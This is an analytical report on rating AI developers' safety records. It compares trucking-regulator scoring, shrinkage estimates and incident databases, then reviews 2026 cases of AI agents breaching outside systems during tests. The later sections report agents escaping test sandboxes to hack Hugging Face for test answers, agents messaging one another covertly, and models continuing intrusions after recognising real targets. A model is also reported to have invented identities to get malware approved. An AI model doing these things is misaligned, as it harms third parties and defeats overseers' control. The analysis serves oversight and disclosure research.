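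FMCSA has approved a redesign that addresses some of these criticisms. Its November 2024 notice lists seven changes, including simpler severity weights, more emphasis on recent violations and a way to calculate percentiles without fixed groups. FMCSA's *Approved Changes to SMS Methodology* explains that a violation's exact weight turned out to matter less than whether the violation had occurred. But the June 2026 methodology document still uses the ten-point severity scale and the fixed groups. The latest revision, in May 2026, only added 19 violations and updated the descriptions of 11 others.

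### Shrinkage

A carrier with 1 crash and 10 trucks has the same raw crash rate as one with 50 crashes and 500 trucks. The larger carrier's rate is much more certain, and an estimate should reflect that. Shrinkage does this by pulling each carrier's rate towards the average for all carriers, more strongly when there is less data.

The usual version for counts of incidents assumes that each carrier's crashes follow a Poisson distribution around its own true rate. It also assumes that the true rates vary across carriers according to a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for quantities that cannot be negative. The gamma distribution has two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/b and its variance is a/b². The best estimate of a carrier's rate, in the sense of the average over all the rates it might have, is then

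estimated rate = (a + incidents) / (b + exposure)

The formula adds *a* incidents and *b* units of exposure to each carrier's record, where *a*/*b* is the average carrier's rate. A carrier with no record therefore gets the average rate. As a carrier's exposure grows, *a* and *b* matter less and the estimate approaches the carrier's raw rate.

For illustration, let a be 1 and b be 30 vehicles, each observed for 18 months. The average is then 3.3 crashes per 100 vehicles, close to the 3.4 in GAO's data. The spread of the true rates is an assumption.

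| Vehicles | Crashes | Raw rate per 100 vehicles | Estimate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 10 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 6.5 |

The two carriers with a raw rate of 10 crashes per 100 vehicles now have very different estimates. The large carrier's estimate is 9.6 (51/530), with 94% of the weight on its own record. The small carrier's is 5 (2/40), with only 25% of the weight on its own record. The small carrier's true rate is also much less certain, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 13.9, compared with 7.2 to 12.4 for the large carrier.

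Shrinkage can also reverse a ranking. The one-truck carrier with one crash has ten times the raw crash rate of the carrier with 50 crashes among 500 trucks. After shrinkage, the one-truck carrier looks safer, because its single crash is much weaker evidence of a high rate than the larger carrier's 50.

Estimating a and b from the population itself is called empirical Bayes. GAO calculated such estimates for a sample of carriers. FMCSA instead relies on its data minimums and on ranking carriers within groups. GAO pointed out that grouping carriers with few inspections together only compares one imprecise rate with another.

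Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate across all carriers, but a small carrier that really is dangerous will look closer to average than it should until its record grows. The owner of an unusually safe small firm could also reasonably object that other carriers' crashes make the firm look more dangerous than it is.

### Grades with a limit on wrong orderings

Even with better estimates, a grader must decide which carriers are far enough apart to put in different classes. The grader can use the rule Kline, Rose and Walters applied to large employers, which treats two firms as tied unless the probability that one is worse than the other exceeds 80%.

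Under the 80% rule, the table's 500-truck carrier and the ten-truck carrier with one crash should get different grades, because there is an 89% probability that the larger carrier has the higher crash rate. The two ten-truck carriers should tie, although only one has crashed, because the probability that it has the higher rate is only 75%. A full ranking would put the carrier with no crashes first, with a 25% chance that this order is wrong.

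With more than two firms, the grades also have to be consistent. If A shares a grade with B, and B with C, then A and C must share it too, even if the grader could tell them apart by comparing them directly. The grader therefore has to assign all the grades together, weighing the pairs put in the wrong order against the information lost to ties.

There was far more data on the employers than there is on most trucking companies. The researchers sent roughly 84,000 applications to 108 employers, about 780 each, and decided what to send to each one. They later graded 97 of the employers, but the data supported only four grades. Those 97 firms form 4,656 pairs, so an expected error rate of 5.2% means about 240 pairs in the wrong order. FMCSA's percentiles have up to a hundred steps, though the records behind them may contain only three inspections.

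### Inspecting a company and publishing its score

How precise a score has to be depends on what people do with it. FMCSA officials told GAO that the system was mainly a "general radar screen" for deciding where to intervene. In fiscal year 2012, the agency sent 24,126 warning letters, while 855 carriers had to stop operating because they failed an on-site investigation. A bad score could lead to an investigation, but FMCSA could not declare a carrier unfit from the score alone. The investigation produced new evidence, which could correct a false alarm.

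A customer who sees a bad score on a website will probably hire another carrier. FMCSA used to publish most of the scores. It warned readers not to draw conclusions from them about a carrier's safety, but it also promoted them as an aid to business decisions. GAO found that the Department of Defense had included the scores in its minimum criteria for companies that carry hazardous munitions. Insurers, shippers and freight brokers reportedly used them too. Several trade associations sued FMCSA for publishing the scores.

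In 2015 Congress removed freight carriers' scores from public view through the Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act. FMCSA still uses the scores to choose carriers for intervention, and a freight carrier can log in to see its own. The restriction does not cover bus companies.

Taking the scores down also had drawbacks. An industry representative in Colorado told GAO that carriers felt pressure to improve their scores to gain an advantage over competitors. Buyers also lost information that was somewhat related to crash rates, though imprecise for a single carrier. Still, Congress's distinction makes sense for small carriers, because losing customers over a score based on three inspections can hurt them far more than a letter from the regulator.

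Using the same data to decide whether a carrier may operate would require even more precision. FMCSA was planning this in 2014 and expected to propose a rule that May, but GAO warned that limited data could misrepresent a carrier's safety. Land Line's *Flurry of rules from FMCSA headed your way?* (2026) lists a proposal on safety fitness procedures with a target date of November 2026.

A carrier needs a way to correct its record, since one mistaken violation can decide whether a small firm is flagged. Truckers had long complained that the officer or agency that issued a violation often decided the appeal too. Land Line's *All 50 states now using DataQ process that promises to be fairer* reports that every state now has a three-stage review, with deadlines of 21, 21 and 45 days. An officer can no longer reject a correction alone, independent experts handle the second stage, and a senior official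 or panel makes the final decision.

### Applying this to AI developers

Shrinkage works for trucking because hundreds of thousands of carriers do similar work, enough to estimate both the average crash rate and how much carriers differ. There are only a handful of leading AI developers. If six of them published comparable incident rates, each measured without error, and such rates follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for their true variance would still run from 0.39 to 6.0 times the estimate.

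In the shrinkage formula, b equals the mean divided by the variance, so b would be uncertain by a factor of about 15. With the same uncertainty, the estimate for the ten-truck carrier with one crash could be anywhere between 4.1 and 7.8 crashes per 100 vehicles, instead of 5.0. With so few developers, the result would depend heavily on how much the assessor assumed they differ.

The developers would also have to be comparable. For unsafe driving and crashes, FMCSA separates fleets made up mostly of tractor-trailers and motor coaches from other fleets because their operations are too different. Averaging the records of a company that sells coding agents and one that runs a companion chatbot may not give a sensible starting point for either. Percentile thresholds would also work poorly, because a threshold at the 65th percentile would flag about two of six developers whether all six were safe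 or all were dangerous.

Deployments of a single developer's model might form a better population. If thousands of customers use the model for similar tasks, shrinkage could help the developer find the deployments with unusually high incident rates. Shrinkage would not show whether the model was safe, because a fault common to every deployment would raise the average that all the estimates shrink towards.

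Other parts of the trucking system work without a large population of companies. An assessor can require a minimum amount of exposure before classifying a developer, and can treat "not enough data" as a separate class rather than a kind of "safe". Anyone assigning letter grades to AI companies can give two of them the same grade when the evidence doesn't separate them. A regulator can use a weak signal to decide which developer to inspect first, as long as it bases any further action on the inspection rather than the signal.

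## Counting public incidents by developer

The simplest way to sort AI developers by track record is to count the incidents reported about each company. A raw count doesn't account for how much each company's systems are used. The US trucking regulator divides a carrier's violations by its number of inspections or vehicles, but for most kinds of AI harm, nobody publishes the usage figures needed for a similar calculation.

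### How news reports become incidents

The AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, is one of the largest public collections of AI incidents. It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Anyone can submit a news report, and contributors need only a plausible argument that harm occurred. Editors review the submissions and group reports about the same event into one incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports the database held in March 2025.

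Each incident record has a field for the developer, meaning anyone who produced all or part of the system, and another for the deployer, meaning whoever was responsible for the system in use. A company can therefore be listed as the developer in an incident that another firm or a criminal caused using that company's model.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify 1,600 of these incidents by type of risk, cause and severity of harm. The team has spot-checked the classifications but has not completed a systematic validation, and it advises readers to treat any pattern as indicative.

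### The shares by developer

An older, undated page from the MIT AI Risk Initiative lists OpenAI (14%) and Meta (10%) as the alleged developers with the most incidents. These percentages are shares of the incidents since 2015 attributed to the ten most frequently reported developers, not of all incidents. According to the same page, the developer is unknown in almost half of reported incidents.

If these figures are taken literally, the ten developers are nearly tied. The other eight would share 76%, an average of 9.5% each, and none could have more than Meta's 10%. If the tracker counted "unknown" as one of the ten, the other named companies would have smaller shares. Either way, OpenAI's lead over Meta is no more than about 4% of all incidents, so identifying the unknown developers could easily reverse it.

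Alphabet ranks first, ahead of OpenAI, in a different collection of reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the AI Incident Database with two other collections and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. It also used a different rule for assigning responsibility, which counts the organisations that provided or deployed the system but not the suppliers of its components.

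Database entries also vary in how much harm they represent. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, which together described between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Almost all of these instances came from two entries that summarised many conversations. In the OECD's incident monitor, 77 entries matched, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed summaries and duplicates.

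### From a harm to an entry

Public counts include an error only if someone notices it. A chatbot user who gets an abusive answer sees the problem at once, but if the hospital group's AI agent sends a patient a letter with the wrong dose of a blood thinner, the patient may not know what the dose should have been. Counts therefore tend to favour companies whose software works in the background over those that make chatbots or cars. They also miss slow harms, such as emotional dependence, which rarely produce a single event to report, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026).

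The patient then has to find out that an AI system wrote the letter. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that most electronic health records do not flag decisions that AI has informed. Even a patient who suspects AI may not know which company trained the model, since the letter carries the hospital's name instead. A developer with a famous app is easier to identify than one that supplies models to other businesses or one whose tool is misused by anonymous people. In 9.4% of the incidents that Richards and colleagues analysed, neither the developer nor the deployer was known, and four in five of these involved deepfakes (fabricated images, videos or recordings of real people).

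Someone who knows about the error must also be willing to make it public. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects incidents from posts on X, notes that confidentiality can stop professional developers from sharing what they have seen. Consumers have no such constraint, so companies that sell to them look worse than those that sell to businesses. Companies seldom report on themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to companies' filings with the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. A laboratory that discloses its own failures, as some did in 2026, raises its count relative to competitors that stay silent.

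The error then has to interest a journalist. The press prefers surprising or controversial stories, and the AI Incident Database draws almost entirely on reports in English. Large companies in English-speaking countries get more coverage, so the hospital's little-known vendor is likely to stay out of the news.

Last, somebody has to submit the article. According to Richards and colleagues, most submitters have sent only one report, while a handful have sent hundreds. Seven incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire from sound. A small team of the database's editors submitted many of those reports, so ShotSpotter's prominence may partly reflect what the editors were looking for.

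Small differences at each stage multiply. If half of a business vendor's harms pass each of the five stages, about 3% reach the database, compared with about 17% for a consumer company if 70% of its harms pass each stage. The consumer company would have more than five times as many recorded incidents even if both had caused the same number of harms. These percentages are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

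### When the firm with more incidents has the lower rate

A company's count is the product of three quantities:

reported incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share reported

Only the middle quantity describes how safe the company's systems are. The next table shows two invented chatbot companies.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents in a year | 60 | 12 |
| Users | 600 million | 20 million |
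| Incidents per million users | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Messages per day | 6 billion | 2 billion |
| Incidents per billion daily messages | 10 | 6 |

Firm A has five times as many incidents as Firm B but only one-sixth the rate per user. Firm B's users each send ten times as many messages, perhaps because it sells a companion chatbot, so Firm B has the lower rate per message. If the press were also three times as likely to report a failure by Firm A, correcting for this would cut Firm A's rate per message by two-thirds, and Firm A would look safer again.

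Calculating a rate of harm requires choosing a unit of exposure. For medical AI, Santoro considers counting each output the system generates, each clinical decision it informs, or each patient visit in which it is active. These units give different rates for the same harms. Counting outputs, for example, would include hundreds of background calculations during a single hospital stay.

For some harms, researchers can estimate exposure from partial data. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that conversations in which American users sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%.

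After allowing for rough errors in all four numbers, Mengesha and colleagues put a 59% probability on use growing while the rate of harm fell, and 10% on the rate rising. They put the remaining 32% on changes too small to classify. Their estimate cannot show which company is safer, because they applied figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT to every chatbot.

### A test against mandatory crash reports

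Researchers can rarely check a public count of incidents against a more complete one. Driverless cars are an exception, because California's DMV requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these reports to test how much an analyst could learn from the AI Incident Database alone.

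Their model borrows from epidemiology, where officials have to act on incomplete case counts. It assigns a type of incident, rather than a company, to one of six phases:

| Phase | Pattern |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, which does not prove that none happened |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and their rate is low |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use |
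| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate stays high |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild, and controls work |

The model first corrects incident counts for reporting delays, which averaged 170 days for autonomous vehicles. It then divides the counts by exposure and adjusts for media attention where necessary. Fixed rules assign each month to a phase based on the level of the resulting series and whether it is rising.

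For autonomous vehicles, the researchers measured exposure by the mileage that companies report to the DMV, which covered only December 2020 to November 2024. They had no direct measure of deepfake use, so they counted the stars, a kind of bookmark, that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake projects, and halved the weight of each star every 24 months. Stars indicate interest in a tool but don't measure how many deepfakes each user makes, which may range from one to thousands.

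The database listed 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, with at most four in any month, while the DMV received up to 22 collision reports a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, and only 0.199 at the best time lag tested.

Abraham and colleagues then assigned phases to each series separately. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two classifications achieve:

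κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. The study gives the overlap as 85 months, but its stated dates span only 74.

The phases could not match in 46 of the 85 months, because the database had no incidents in those months while the DMV had collisions. In the other 39 months, only 13 matched. The two series also seem to cover different vehicles. The database includes Teslas with a human driver supervising, while the DMV data cover only autonomous test vehicles in California. The result is therefore stronger evidence against inferring safety trends from a general news database than against news reports as a source.

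Dividing by mileage changed the result only slightly, from a flat incident count to an apparent fall in incidents per million miles. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the incidents reflect growth in driving rather than worsening safety. That is plausible, but chance could easily have produced a decline of this size (p = 0.274).

The researchers had more success when they read the reports themselves, setting aside the Tesla incidents and focusing on California. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so changes in the number of incidents would mostly come from changes in how much the cars drove. They found three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, the June 2022 crash that showed Cruise had entered the market, and the October 2023 crash that led to Cruise's exit. According to Abraham and colleagues, this reading identified two of the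 changes that mattered most for policy.

This is weaker evidence for expert judgment than it may appear. The researchers did the reading themselves and already knew what had happened to Cruise. They also acknowledge that they found changes in which companies were driving and how much, rather than in the risk per mile, which someone comparing Waymo with Cruise would have needed.

The deepfake results show how much a phase can depend on its definition. Abraham and colleagues used a model to identify a shift in March 2022, after which the adjusted level of incidents stayed above its earlier baseline for 43 months. They got the same result when they varied their assumptions. Under the six-phase rules, the later period was "endemic, mitigated", but the researchers changed the label to "endemic, unmitigated" because they knew of no intervention that had reduced the risk. Their judgment is reasonable,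 but a policymaker would respond very differently to the two labels. The researchers present the framework as a way to structure expert judgment, not to replace it.

### An index for insurers

Insurers need to know whether AI is becoming more or less risky per unit of use. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to answer this for the most advanced AI systems by comparing how much two indices grew between 2023 and 2025.

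The incident index averages four series, each set to 1 in its first year where possible: generative-AI incidents from the AI Incident Database; lawsuits; OpenAI's figures on content moderation and reports of child abuse material; and Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index combines ChatGPT and Gemini user numbers, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text that models process, and business spending on model access, which counts double.

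By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. The ratio of incidents to usage was therefore 0.196, a fall of about 80%. The ratio also fell in 44 of 45 variants that left out one or two of the series. It rose only in the variant that left out both the database and the lawsuits, leaving just the companies' own figures. Trout and colleagues attribute the rise to missing data for 2023.

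The variants show that the result does not depend on one source, but they cannot correct a bias that several sources share. If the share of incidents that the index captured had fallen by 80%, the ratio would have fallen by the same amount even with no change in the true rate of incidents per use. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting has grown as AI failures have become less newsworthy. A database that relies on a few prolific submitters may also capture a smaller share of incidents after a nineteenfold increase in use.

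The report acknowledges other problems. Three annual figures cannot establish a trend. The incident index mixes harm that occurred, misuse that a company stopped, and claims not proved in court. A company that invests more in detection finds more violations. Newer models also inflate usage by generating far more text for the same task. Most of the usage data comes from consumers, although the report is mainly about AI agents in business, where firms have reason to keep failures quiet.

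The only comparison within a single company found a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew by a factor of 5.1 and daily ChatGPT messages by a factor of 5.8, so the number of actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. Better detection could have hidden a larger improvement. The overall index is some evidence that incidents have grown more slowly than use, but it gives an insurer no basis for charging one developer more than another.

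### What a count can support

Incident databases are most useful for finding kinds of harm that a developer or regulator had not considered. Richards and colleagues grouped recurring cases and found 41 Tesla crashes, several involving emergency vehicles. An investigator can use a cluster like this to identify a specific fault to look for, but not to estimate how often Teslas crash per mile. A hospital can similarly search for past failures of medical chatbots and use them to design its own tests.

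News reports can also record what happened after a harm. Fake nude images of pupils that circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, led to a police investigation and calls for new laws. Richards and colleagues consider this record of how institutions respond more valuable than the technical lessons the database's founders hoped for, because news articles rarely explain why a system failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers have more complete data, but outsiders cannot study it when companies keep it internal.

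If the reports are accurate and describe separate events, a count also gives the minimum number of harms that occurred. This is enough to disprove a claim that something never happens, or to justify asking a developer for its logs. Trucking regulators similarly use scores to decide whom to inspect, and an inspection can correct a misleading score.

In a published ranking of developers by incident count, a company near the top may have dangerous systems, many users, or heavy press coverage. A company with no public incidents may be safe, have few users, or be good at keeping incidents out of the news. Without similar levels of use and reporting, the counts don't support labeling either company "safe" or "unsafe".

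New reporting laws may not fix this soon. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI require some developers to report serious incidents to authorities, but neither requires the authorities to publish the reports. Buyers can ask vendors for unpublished information, so the hospital group should ask its vendor how many letters the agent has written, how many of them staff checked, and how many errors they found.

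## The agent breaches disclosed in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during testing. In several of these cases the company gave its own account of what happened and when, whereas counts based on press reports depend on which harms journalists learn about. If incidents can be used to classify the leading developers as safe or unsafe at all, these cases should be a better basis than press counts.

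### What the companies reported

The best-known case began with a test of hacking skill. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents should have had no internet access, but in July they got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by exploiting a loophole instead of doing what was asked. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed this the next day.

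Another OpenAI breach happened earlier but was disclosed later. An agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out a timeline from documents released to Australia's parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public two weeks later.

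OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, which found that Claude models had broken into three organisations. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models, left them connected.

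The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) covers the Meta and Google cases. It gives no date for Meta's breach and does not mention who first noticed either breach. All dates in the table are in 2026.

| Case | Date of event | Date of disclosure | Who found it | Cause given | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | From 10 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face; OpenAI later identified its own agents | Agents cheated on very hard tests and cooperated without permission | Agents ran code on dozens of servers and took credentials and limited private data |
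| OpenAI: Medicare | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | 24 September, by the prime minister | OpenAI, in a later review | The model took actions that OpenAI did not intend | The agent read non-public statistics and program files; OpenAI found no sign that it saw patient records |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic, in a later review | Irregular's test environment had internet access by mistake | Models took credentials, reached several hundred rows of company data and ran malicious code on 15 outside systems |
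| Meta: one company | Not stated | 5 August | Not stated | Misconfiguration during testing by Irregular | The model hacked the company |
| Google: three companies | May | 18 September, after a press inquiry | Not stated | Not stated; Irregular ran the tests | The model hacked the companies |

### A class that takes in almost everyone

The simplest class would be developers that have had a breach. It includes four of the best-known developers, so it doesn't help a buyer choose among them.

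Knowing that a developer is in the class also reveals little about how it differs from developers outside it. Suppose, using invented figures, that one developer in ten is unsafe, and that 90% of the unsafe ones and 80% of the safe ones have disclosed a breach. Learning that a developer has disclosed one then raises the probability that it is unsafe from 10% to only 11%. Any label that would also apply to most safe developers has the same weakness.

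A developer outside the class may not have looked for breaches. Until 23 July, Anthropic would have been outside it too, although its first breach was in April. The two victims that Anthropic had initially reached had not noticed anything either.

### Counting the breaches

The ranking of the four companies by number of breaches depends on whether one counts organisations, events or affected runs. Anthropic's agents breached three organisations, as did Google's, and Meta's breached one. OpenAI's breached at least three, because they also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. The table lists two events for OpenAI and three for Anthropic. Anthropic had six affected runs, and OpenAI probably had many more because a group of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

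The number of incidents a company finds also depends on how many runs it has searched. Anthropic found one incident for every 47,000 runs it reviewed. If another company had the same rate but reviewed only 10,000 runs, it would have an 81% chance of finding none.

The breaches a company finds also depend on where it looks. Anthropic's review covered cybersecurity tests. On 18 July, five days before the review began, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while performing example tasks on random web pages. Anthropic disclosed that case in October. OpenAI's review covered training as well as evaluation, so dividing its breaches by its billions of runs would not give a rate comparable to Anthropic's. Anthropic counted only runs in which the model could have reached the internet, whereas many of OpenAI's may have carried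 no such risk.

Outsiders also find cases. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website. It also found failed attempts on a Canadian government site, but could not confidently link those to OpenAI. Anyone who counts breaches has to decide whether to include failed attempts and how to treat those that nobody can attribute.

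The totals are also likely to change. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

### One testing firm, three companies

Irregular ran the tests in which Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models broke into other organisations. Its spokesperson said Meta's case involved the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Seven of the breaches in the table therefore occurred in one firm's tests, and at least four of them seem to have resulted from the same fault.

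If each of the three companies ran its own test environment, with an independent 10% chance of leaving it open to the internet, all three would make that mistake only 0.1% of the time. If they all used one tester with the same 10% chance, all three would be exposed 10% of the time. Three breaches with a common tester are therefore good evidence of a problem at the tester, but much weaker evidence that each company has poor security.

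When only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed breaches, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Meta and Google have since disclosed breaches too, but because both used Irregular, their cases are much weaker evidence of a pattern than two independent cases would be.

The companies still bear some responsibility even though the breaches had a shared cause, because each company chose the tester and could have checked its work. Anthropic acknowledges that either it or the tester could have tested the network beforehand or watched the logs as the models worked.

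Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had instructions to break in and believed they were in a simulation. This explanation fits some of the runs better than others. In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself otherwise. A newer internal model stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

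Anthropic sees this as consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. In October it disclosed that Mythos 5 had invented identities to get malware approved during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, and that the model was very hard to redirect, even after Anthropic told it that real people were involved. A mistaken belief that it was in a simulation can hardly explain why the model continued after being told this.

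### Speed of discovery and disclosure

Companies differ more clearly in how quickly they found and disclosed their breaches. The next table gives the number of days from the earliest breach in each case to discovery and disclosure. It uses 20 July as the date OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face breach and 12 August for the Medicare breach, although OpenAI may have known about the latter sooner. Ranges are given where only the month of an event is known.

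| Case | Breach to discovery | Discovery to disclosure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 10 days | 1 day | 11 days |
| Anthropic | 85 to 114 days | 6 days | 91 to 120 days |
| OpenAI: Medicare | 54 days | 43 days | 97 days |
| Google | Unknown | Unknown | 110 to 140 days |

OpenAI has both the shortest and the longest known time from discovery to disclosure, so neither "fast" nor "slow" fits the company as a whole. The circumstances probably explain part of the difference. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement, so OpenAI could only decide whether to admit its role, whereas nobody outside OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach.

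OpenAI is responsible for only part of the 43-day delay in the Medicare case. Its email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later, and the Australian government then took two weeks to go public. A senior official at the agency planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The 29 days before the email are harder to excuse, and Kwon apologised for the company's response. He told the hearing that it was "better to inform, even with partial information".

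The discovery date for Hugging Face is also open to dispute. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The company opened a security incident on 5 July, but the people who handled it did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. One day is a fair figure for disclosure of the Hugging Face breach, but about eight weeks, counted from late May, better describes how long OpenAI took to reveal that its agents were getting out of their test environments.

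Companies could still be usefully classified by speed if they published when any employee first noticed a problem and when they told the victim. Anthropic's report comes close, because it gives dates for the start of the review, the discovery and the notice to victims.

### OpenAI's deadlines

OpenAI will publish future cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation, according to *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer, so neither deadline would probably apply to a case similar to the Hugging Face or Medicare ones. Security and legal obligations can also delay publication.

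The framework followed an episode that OpenAI had not disclosed, in which its agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters published the story. It also reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff. It regarded the episode as an example of misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases.

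That argument is only partly right. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning of it. The wiki episode may not have been serious enough to qualify, but OpenAI had at least one standard with a deadline that it could have adapted.

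Forlini (2026) notes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the new framework is voluntary. OpenAI can therefore still withhold cases. The first six cases published under the framework included behaviour dating back to October 2025.

### What the Manifold ledger measures

Manifold Security, an AI company, keeps a ledger of incidents in which agents caused harm that their operators had not intended. By 30 October it held 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first action in an incident to disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully explained the root cause in 24% of the incidents and gave the exact model and version in 12%.

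The last figure is the biggest problem for anyone who wants to sort by track record. If a report doesn't give the model's version, a buyer can't tell whether the incident involved the model on offer or one the developer has since replaced.

Manifold sells security products for AI agents, including the risk-mapping platform described in SiliconANGLE's *Manifest platform from Manifold targets AI agent supply chain security gaps* (2026). It therefore has a commercial interest in showing that developers disclose too little. This doesn't make its counts wrong, but deciding whether a company has "fully" explained a cause requires some judgment.

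The median of 70 days depends on which action counts as the first. For Hugging Face, OpenAI's timeline begins with a message that an agent left for others on 12 May, 70 days before the disclosure. Counting from the first use of Hugging Face credentials gives 11 days.

The ledger also leaves out incidents that are still secret. If there were 40 of these, all with longer disclosure delays than the 59 in the ledger, the true median would be the ledger's 50th-shortest delay, which only nine of the 59 exceed. The median can also rise for a good reason. A company that searches its old logs and publishes what it finds adds long delays to the ledger, while one that never searches adds none.

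Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years". He also thought the right delay depends on the type of incident and how long a company needs to fix the weakness. Publishing too early can help attackers, so a single deadline for every case would be a poor standard. Telling the victim does not carry the same risk, so companies can do it much sooner.

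### Silence is not a clean record

No Chinese developer appears in the table of breaches. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at a different kind of disclosure, published safety tests, for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express reports that SemiAnalysis found model-specific results for only 31 of them (3.6%), and that only nine had such results by launch.

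These companies may have run tests without publishing them, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. Its count also covers tests rather than breaches. But it shows that these companies rarely publish evidence about the safety of particular models. According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mostly govern applications and do not require developers to publish risk assessments based on a model's capabilities. Such companies would probably report no breaches whether or not their agents had broken into anything.

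The less likely a company is to disclose a breach, the weaker its silence is as evidence that it has had none. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company has had a breach. Its silence lowers that chance to 9% if it would have disclosed a breach with 90% probability, but only to 47% if it would have done so with 10% probability. The rule of three cannot be applied here because outsiders do not know how many runs the company has checked. A silent developer belongs in the class "not enough data", as does an American company that has never searched its logs.

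### Should disclosure count in a company's favour?

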